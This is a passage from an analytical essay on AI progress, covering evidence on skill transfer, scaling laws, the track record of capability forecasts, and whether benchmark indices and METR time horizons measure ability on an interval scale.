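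The comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness. Developers could broaden the training text by downloading more of what people had already written on the web, but somebody has to build each environment. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the supplier Mechanize, which says an engineer spends about a week on each environment, meant to fix one observed failure. Reed thinks that practice data for most jobs can only come from using AI in those jobs, and would have expected companies to publish good evidence of generalisation by now if they had it.

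Developers' purchases of specialised data don't show how much skills transfer, because, as Greg Burnham of Epoch AI points out, the data could also improve other skills. The purchases do rule out perfect transfer, because nobody would pay for a skill that other training had already fully supplied. To measure transfer, a developer would have to leave out one kind of practice and compare the results.

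### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

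Without the material, the score still rose by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 points with it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. The figure is 73% if we convert the scores to log-odds, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The loss looks larger if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

General training evidently accounts for most of the released model's improvement in hacking over its predecessor, which scored 33%. Removing the hacking data should have left the released model close to 33% if hacking were a completely separate ability that needed its own data, and should have made almost no difference if a single ability determined everything. The result is between the two, but closer to the second.

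But hacking is closely related to programming, since a model has to understand a program before it can exploit a flaw in it, and Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept the general coding tasks. Thomson's theory would therefore also predict a large carry-over. We can't tell from this case whether programming practice would help with negotiation or medicine.

We also don't know how complete the removal was. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security-related data from reinforcement learning and from an earlier stage called mid-training. But K3.1 Pro starts from K3, which had already been trained on a vast amount of text, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training across "hundreds of downstream domains". Some security-related material could have remained in either set of training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails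 frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. If that's true, K3 may have started with security knowledge that it rarely managed to use, and further training may have made it use that knowledge more reliably.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 is less controlled than comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because so much of the training changed after K3. Independent tests still support the general picture, and they show that removing the material didn't leave K3.1 Pro weak at hacking. In July, K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK and US assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In December, the UK's AI Security Institute found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude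 Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### The mathematical results of late 2026

Experiments on transfer usually test models on problems that people have already solved, but in the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models began solving large numbers of unsolved problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof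 is checked in Lean*, 2026).

Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reached the same result separately. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

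On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. An internal model built an operator with no such subspace, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result.

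Whatever these models learned from solved problems carried over to hundreds of unsolved ones, which had no answers to copy. Developers did not train them separately for each problem. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the many-abilities view in which developers have to train every narrow skill separately. It also makes the dispute over reliability less important than it seemed. Perhaps training only helped the models put together long sequences of steps that they could already take individually. If so, greater reliability was enough to produce proofs that no person had managed.

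The results are weaker evidence about transfer out of mathematics. A program can check a formal proof however original it is, so developers can give models almost unlimited practice. Mathematics is one of the fields where they have done this most. Someone who thinks AI progress consists of many separate abilities would therefore expect superhuman results in mathematics first. The refutation in computer science adds little evidence of wider transfer, because an algorithm with a proof that it works is also mathematics.

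The two most famous of these results are a counterexample and an algorithm, and in both cases the problem was clear before the model started. Both fall on the first side of Dwarkesh Patel's distinction between solving well-defined problems and inventing new theories. A general model that invented a new branch of mathematics, which other mathematicians then found worth studying, would be better evidence of an ability that extends beyond what a program can score.

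## What scaling predicts, and how past forecasts fared

Even if developers have to train each skill separately, the skills could improve at a predictable rate. Premise 4 is that the ability behind the scores rises predictably with compute and data. The evidence is strong for a model's prediction error, much weaker for its score on any one test, and fairly good for its average score across many tests.

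### The law for prediction error

Researchers usually write the scaling law introduced earlier as

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible error.

With α at 0.05, as in the earlier example, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%. If E is 1.7 and the reducible error is 1, the total error falls from 2.7 to 2.59. Halving the reducible error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Errors have continued to fall because developers keep multiplying their compute.

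The exponent of 0.05 comes from the best-known early version of the law, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2020. Their formula had no E, so the 11% was a share of the whole error. They also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger networks rather than more text. Researchers at DeepMind revised both points in 2022. Their formula has separate terms for the number of adjustable values in the network, N, and the amount of training text, D:

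L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They concluded that N and D should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable values, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text. Based on their estimates of α and β, ten times the compute, split in the best way between N and D, cuts the error above E by about 30%.

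Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but point out that simple versions sometimes break down.

### From prediction error to benchmark scores

A company planning a training run wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional way to predict this, which has two steps. Researchers first fit a curve that relates compute to prediction error, then a second curve that relates prediction error to the score on a particular benchmark. The second step is less reliable than the first.

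Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests only some kinds. If one word in 10,000 depends on knowing chemistry, a model could learn the whole subject and its average error would barely change. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the error on the benchmark's own questions. In a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. A bigger model might give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does, but raise the probability of a plausible wrong answer even more.

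Scoring rules can also turn smooth progress into a sudden jump. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets ten digits right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts. At 70% per digit it succeeds in 2.8%, and at 90% in 35%. Small models would all score close to zero, so researchers would have almost nothing to extrapolate from. *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that the probability a model gives to the correct choice often rises more predictably than its accuracy. But someone who needs the whole number gets little benefit from a model that usually gets each digit right but rarely gets all ten.

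Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, analysed existing data on how benchmark scores change with prediction error. They found that the scores, after a suitable transformation, closely fit a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61% may follow a regular curve of another shape, but a forecaster would have to know the shape in advance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall and then rise again. A better scoring rule removes some of these irregularities but not all.

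*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It skips prediction error and relates accuracy directly to training compute. If the amount of text per adjustable value stays fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law,

−ln(accuracy) = A · C^(−α)

If a model is 50% accurate, the left-hand side is 0.69. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that value, accuracy rises to 71%, 84% and 92% over the next three increases.

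These findings are compatible if scores are predictable mainly for models that share a training recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result that models trained on the same data had matching capabilities when they had the same prediction error, even if they differed in size or design. A company can therefore make useful forecasts for a larger version of a model it already has. Forecasting across several generations is much harder because companies change their data and methods from one to the next.

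### Fourteen points a year

An index of many benchmarks is easier to forecast than a single benchmark because some of the deviations from trend cancel out. If 25 benchmark scores each deviated from their trends by about 10 points, independently of one another, their average would deviate by only about 2. This helps predict overall progress, but it doesn't make any particular skill more predictable.

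The highest score any model has reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 166. At 14 points a year, the top score would have reached about 168 by November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, but they caution that this is just one data point.

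The frontier combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused each company's single speedup, as nostalgebraist suspects, then a new method changed the trend, and the earlier scores would not have shown when it was coming.

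To relate the index to compute, we need to know how fast compute is growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates. Hardware provides 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together they give growth in effective compute of

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They consider this a low-end estimate.

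If the index rises 14 points a year and effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase corresponds to very roughly 14 points. If we divide those points among the three factors in proportion to their logarithms, better hardware contributes about 2.3 points a year, higher investment 5.3 and better algorithms 6.4.

This calculation assumes that effective compute caused the entire rise, that a tenfold gain has the same effect whether it comes from chips or algorithms, and that each point is an equal step anywhere on the scale. It also combines a two-year trend in scores with growth rates from about a decade of data. Finally, it assumes that extra investment reaches the leading models. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, guessed in February that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released a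 year earlier. They were extremely uncertain, because companies disclose so little.

Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute more directly, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share data and algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 9 points on the published index (one unit on the original scale equals about 24 points), with the three families ranging from about 7 to 11. If 9 is right, effective compute would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year to raise the index by 14 points a year.

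We can't tell from the index trend which pair of numbers is right, because nobody observes effective compute directly. Researchers estimate how much of the rise in scores comes from physical compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so the claim that capability rises with effective compute is partly true by definition. If scores rise faster than expected, we can always conclude that algorithms improved faster. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, but their range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. A forecast must also predict progress in algorithms, which depends on what researchers discover.

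### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it has the same form. In symbols,

intelligence = a + b · log₁₀(resources)

so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, b. If we use the index to measure intelligence, the rough calculation above puts b at 14. As a summary of benchmark results this is reasonable, since Ho and colleagues found that capability rises about linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the logarithm depends on the choice of scale. If we measured the same models by the length of the tasks they can do, progress would look more like a power of compute.

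Under Altman's formula, a gain of 42 points would take a thousand times the resources if algorithms didn't improve. Progress has been steady over time because resources have grown exponentially, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether continued exponential growth in effective compute would bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

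### How past forecasts fared

The most ambitious early forecast from compute was the 2020 "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, mostly by comparison with biological quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow and when it would reach that amount. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s.

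Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She was close on spending and hardware prices. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mostly on a study of how much less compute newer programs needed to match an image classifier from 2012. That was an easy task by later standards, and researchers had more room to improve on harder ones.

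A mistake like this can shift the forecast date by a decade or more. If AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020, we would have that much after about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but after about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model gave a median date of 2043, and with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030.

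Correcting a couple of numbers in the forecast yields a date close to what people now expect. Astral Codex Ten calls this impressive, but agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the date. We now have much better estimates of how fast effective compute has grown since 2020, but nobody has checked how much AGI requires, and the forecast depends just as much on that.

Ho and colleagues tested a simpler method. They fitted a straight line to the frontier of the index up to September 2024 and extended it. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just as reasoning models were arriving. A year later, the line was slightly too low. When they used an algorithm to look for a change in the trend, they found that progress had roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from about 8 index points a year to 16. But the same procedure also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that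 had none, so this result isn't strong evidence by itself.

They also extended the line forward from autumn 2025, at about 13 points a year. Converted to the published index, their line was within two points of the best model's score in June 2026, but about seven points too low by November.

Other forecasters predicted individual benchmarks and events. In October 2026, Todd reviewed his own forecasts and those of AI researchers and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems increasingly automate AI research and become superintelligent. The table also includes two quantities from the forecasts above.

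| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 2025 forecasting survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
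| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues, autumn 2025 | frontier of the index | about 167 in November 2026 | 174 |

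Most of these forecasts were too low, even though Todd had expected faster progress than most people did. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

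*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025, and a preliminary update in July 2026 put the figure at about 75%. Even so, Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

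Extrapolating measured quantities has therefore worked fairly well, and forecasters who departed from the recent trend usually did so in the wrong direction. But the forecasts were not independent. Many were too low because reasoning models and better algorithms arrived faster than people expected, so the eight forecasts provide much less evidence than eight separate tests would. Sarma and colleagues also point out that there are too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable the field's methods are.

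### Abilities nobody was measuring

Superintelligence would require many abilities that no benchmark measures, such as running a large organisation for a decade. The forecasting record contains no proper test of whether trends in existing benchmark scores predict such abilities. In a proper test, someone would use those trends to predict performance on a new kind of task before building a way to measure it.

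Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported and from benchmarks they hadn't, which included building factories in a video game and identifying countries from images. If companies were mainly training for well-known tests, the models should have scored much higher on the first group. They scored only about 3 index points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in scores evidently extends beyond the tests that companies advertise. However, all of these abilities already had benchmarks, and companies could still have trained for similar tasks.

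Unsolved mathematics is the closest thing to a real test of whether progress on a benchmark predicts progress on something it doesn't measure. FrontierMath contains problems with known answers, and Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having original insights. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. Models solved such a problem more than a year before that date, soon after FrontierMath scores reached the nineties. Benchmark progress was a good sign in this case, but the benchmark problems and the unsolved ones are closely related, and people can check the answers to both.

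A comparison with everyday research work gave a very different result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) took estimates, derived from index scores, of how long a task models should be able to complete 80% of the time, and compared them with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out. Converting scores into task lengths could fail even if the scores were perfectly predictable, because it depends on a relationship between two kinds of task that may not hold outside the original data.

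Premise 4 is therefore well supported for benchmark averages, at least over a year or two. For abilities nobody has yet measured, the evidence is a success in mathematics and a large miss in ordinary research work.

### What could end the trend

Money is the most obvious limit. A company that invests $10 billion in computing this year and increases that amount 2.5-fold annually will be investing almost $1 trillion a year after five years, and more than the annual output of the United States after nine. Growth at this rate has to end fairly soon unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. It has already slowed from its peak. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

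If investment stopped growing, then by the rough division above, the index would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14. The slowdown would probably be larger than that, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and the number of researchers to slow, not counting any help from automated research.

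More chips also need more electricity. If computation per unit of energy improves 1.5-fold a year, the same rate as computation per dollar, power use would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to sustain the trend. A company that uses one gigawatt today would need nearly 100 gigawatts in five years, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Companies can order chips much faster than anyone can build that many power stations and transmission lines.

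The DeepMind formula from 2022 shows why data could become a limit. If developers run out of new text, D stops growing and the error cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the network becomes. Andrew Ng thinks developers have already more or less used up the public web. Genewein and colleagues expect that models may get around the shortage fairly smoothly by generating their own data through practice in simulations and in the real world. This is easiest where a program can check the results, so a shortage of text could slow progress in some abilities much more than in others.

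Even if the best models stopped improving, using their current abilities would probably keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Developers could then use far more computation on each problem without increasing their budgets.

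## Whether AI capability has a unit of measurement

A rise of 14 index points a year is steady progress in ability only if the points are equal, so that a model going from 160 to 170 improves as much as one going from 120 to 130. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Critics reply that nothing in the benchmark scores makes the steps equal.

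### Order, equal steps and a true zero

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. Second place is better than third, but the gap between them could be a minute or an hour.

On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 °C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30 °C, and the two increases are also equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 and 68 to 86). But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so 20 °C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

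An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. To say that progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and their scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | speeding up |
| log₂ of the score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | steady |
| square root of that logarithm | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | slowing down |

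All three measures put the models in the same order. If the order is all we know, we can't choose between the trends.

Benchmark percentages don't give AI capability a unit of measurement. The number of correct answers is on a ratio scale, but someone who gets six questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis thinks we have no interval scale for AI capability.

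### How METR measures time horizons

Hours look like a better unit, since an hour is always the same length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the nonprofit METR proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

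The version METR used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four people per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

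Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. The fit determines the time horizon h and β, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

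The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

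The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The people METR timed were new to each project. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code. A two-hour task on this scale could therefore take an employee who knows the project far less than two hours.

### Current figures

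By early 2026, METR's tests had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from an updated set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

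The new set also includes tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The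 growth rate would change if better engineers had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether they had.

Changing the tasks can affect the growth rate too. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision added more than one doubling to the measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a later note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

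### Horizons in other domains

Models that complete week-long software tasks may manage only much shorter tasks in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks. In mid-2025, horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to a little over three hours and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind the other domains.

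Growth was slower in driving, where the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At those rates, the gap between the horizons for software tasks and driving widens about fivefold each year. The measure hardly worked for video, because the time a person needed for a task poorly predicted whether a model would succeed.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides newer and much broader evidence, from workers who evaluated how well AI did thousands of tasks across the labour market. The length of task that models could do doubled about every 2.7 months, faster than METR found for software. But the paper mainly measures progress by success rates, because the doubling time depends on how steeply success falls with task length.

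If a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon grows from one hour to about 1.4 hours when β in METR's equation is 0.8. When β is 0.1, so that task length hardly affects success, the same improvement raises the horizon to more than 16 hours. A short doubling time can therefore mean that models are improving quickly, or only that long tasks aren't much harder for them than short ones.

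### One trend, two pictures

METR's horizons rise ever more steeply when plotted in hours, while Epoch AI's index rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes. The equations are nearly identical, with log h minus log t in METR's where the index has capability minus difficulty, so we'd expect the index to rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon.

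Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon have grown at consistent rates. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At the index's growth rate of 14 points a year, horizons should double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, also 4.3 months.

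We could call this progress exponential or steady, depending on whether we think hours or points better measure ability. Measuring ability in hours leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between them was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

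The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but better measurements wouldn't settle how large the latest gain is, because that depends on the unit. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain in absolute terms is larger than all earlier gains combined. The same step looks modest when counted in doublings. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so there were 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

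Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the time horizon comes from how people do tasks rather than from anything special about AI. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need multiplies. A mathematics question that takes a doctoral student an afternoon might take someone else weeks with the textbooks, but we wouldn't normally say that the student is dozens of times better at mathematics. This supports using the logarithm of the horizon to measure ability, though it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

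The doublings don't seem to be equal even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult the 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

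### Where the index gets its intervals

The size of a step on Epoch AI's index depends on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the score from 50% to 88% takes about two units of capability, and raising it from 88% to 98% takes almost two more. If we replaced the curve with a straight line, the second step would be about a quarter as large as the first.

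Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, tried both a curve and a straight line, and each explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, so the scores can't be used to determine which is right. Lewis considers the choice fairly minor for the overall picture, because a chart of the models' ranks, which has no information about intervals, looks much like a chart of their index scores. The more serious problem is that the index assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

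In an early version of the index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the estimates for older models might be unreliable because those models had few scores. Lewis thinks there was never much reason to expect the index's intervals to match people's impressions.

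### The disputed acceleration of 2024

New benchmarks can also bend a trend. Imagine an index made from knowledge tests and reasoning tests, where models gain 7 points a year on each. Then developers concentrate on reasoning, and models start to gain 12 points a year on reasoning and 2 on knowledge. If the two kinds of test have equal weight, the index still rises by 7 points a year. But if researchers have meanwhile built many new reasoning tests, so that reasoning now has 80% of the weight, it rises by

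0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points a year.

Lewis thinks something like this could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The statistical method should allow for differences in sharpness, but only if its assumption about the shape of the curves is right.

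Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in four measures of progress, fitting eight kinds of curve to each. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, worked best on the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line worked best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

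WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for those conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML hasn't sped up. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

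Lewis doesn't regard those three measures as independent. Most of the mathematics benchmarks also date from 2024 or later. METR's task set combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and Lewis finds that scores started rising faster at about the time models had mastered the short actions. Long tasks probably separate models more sharply, because small differences in reliability on each step add up over many steps.

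Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks could be sharper and the method could be handling them correctly. If the scale were stretched at one level of ability, each company's progress would seem to speed up when its models reached that level. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, when its models were well beyond where OpenAI's had been. That favours a change in training methods over a stretched scale. It is weaker evidence against a tilt towards reasoning tests, because such a tilt would help each company whenever it began to train heavily for reasoning.

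I therefore accept that progress in mathematics and programming sped up with reasoning models, but I don't treat "two to three times" as a measurement of how much faster ability in general was growing.

### Forecasts that survive a change of scale

Many useful claims about AI capability don't need a scale with equal steps. A model that beats another on a test still does so after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores, and rescaling doesn't affect the date on which a model first solved a famous problem. But changing the weights given to different tests can change which model ranks higher. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

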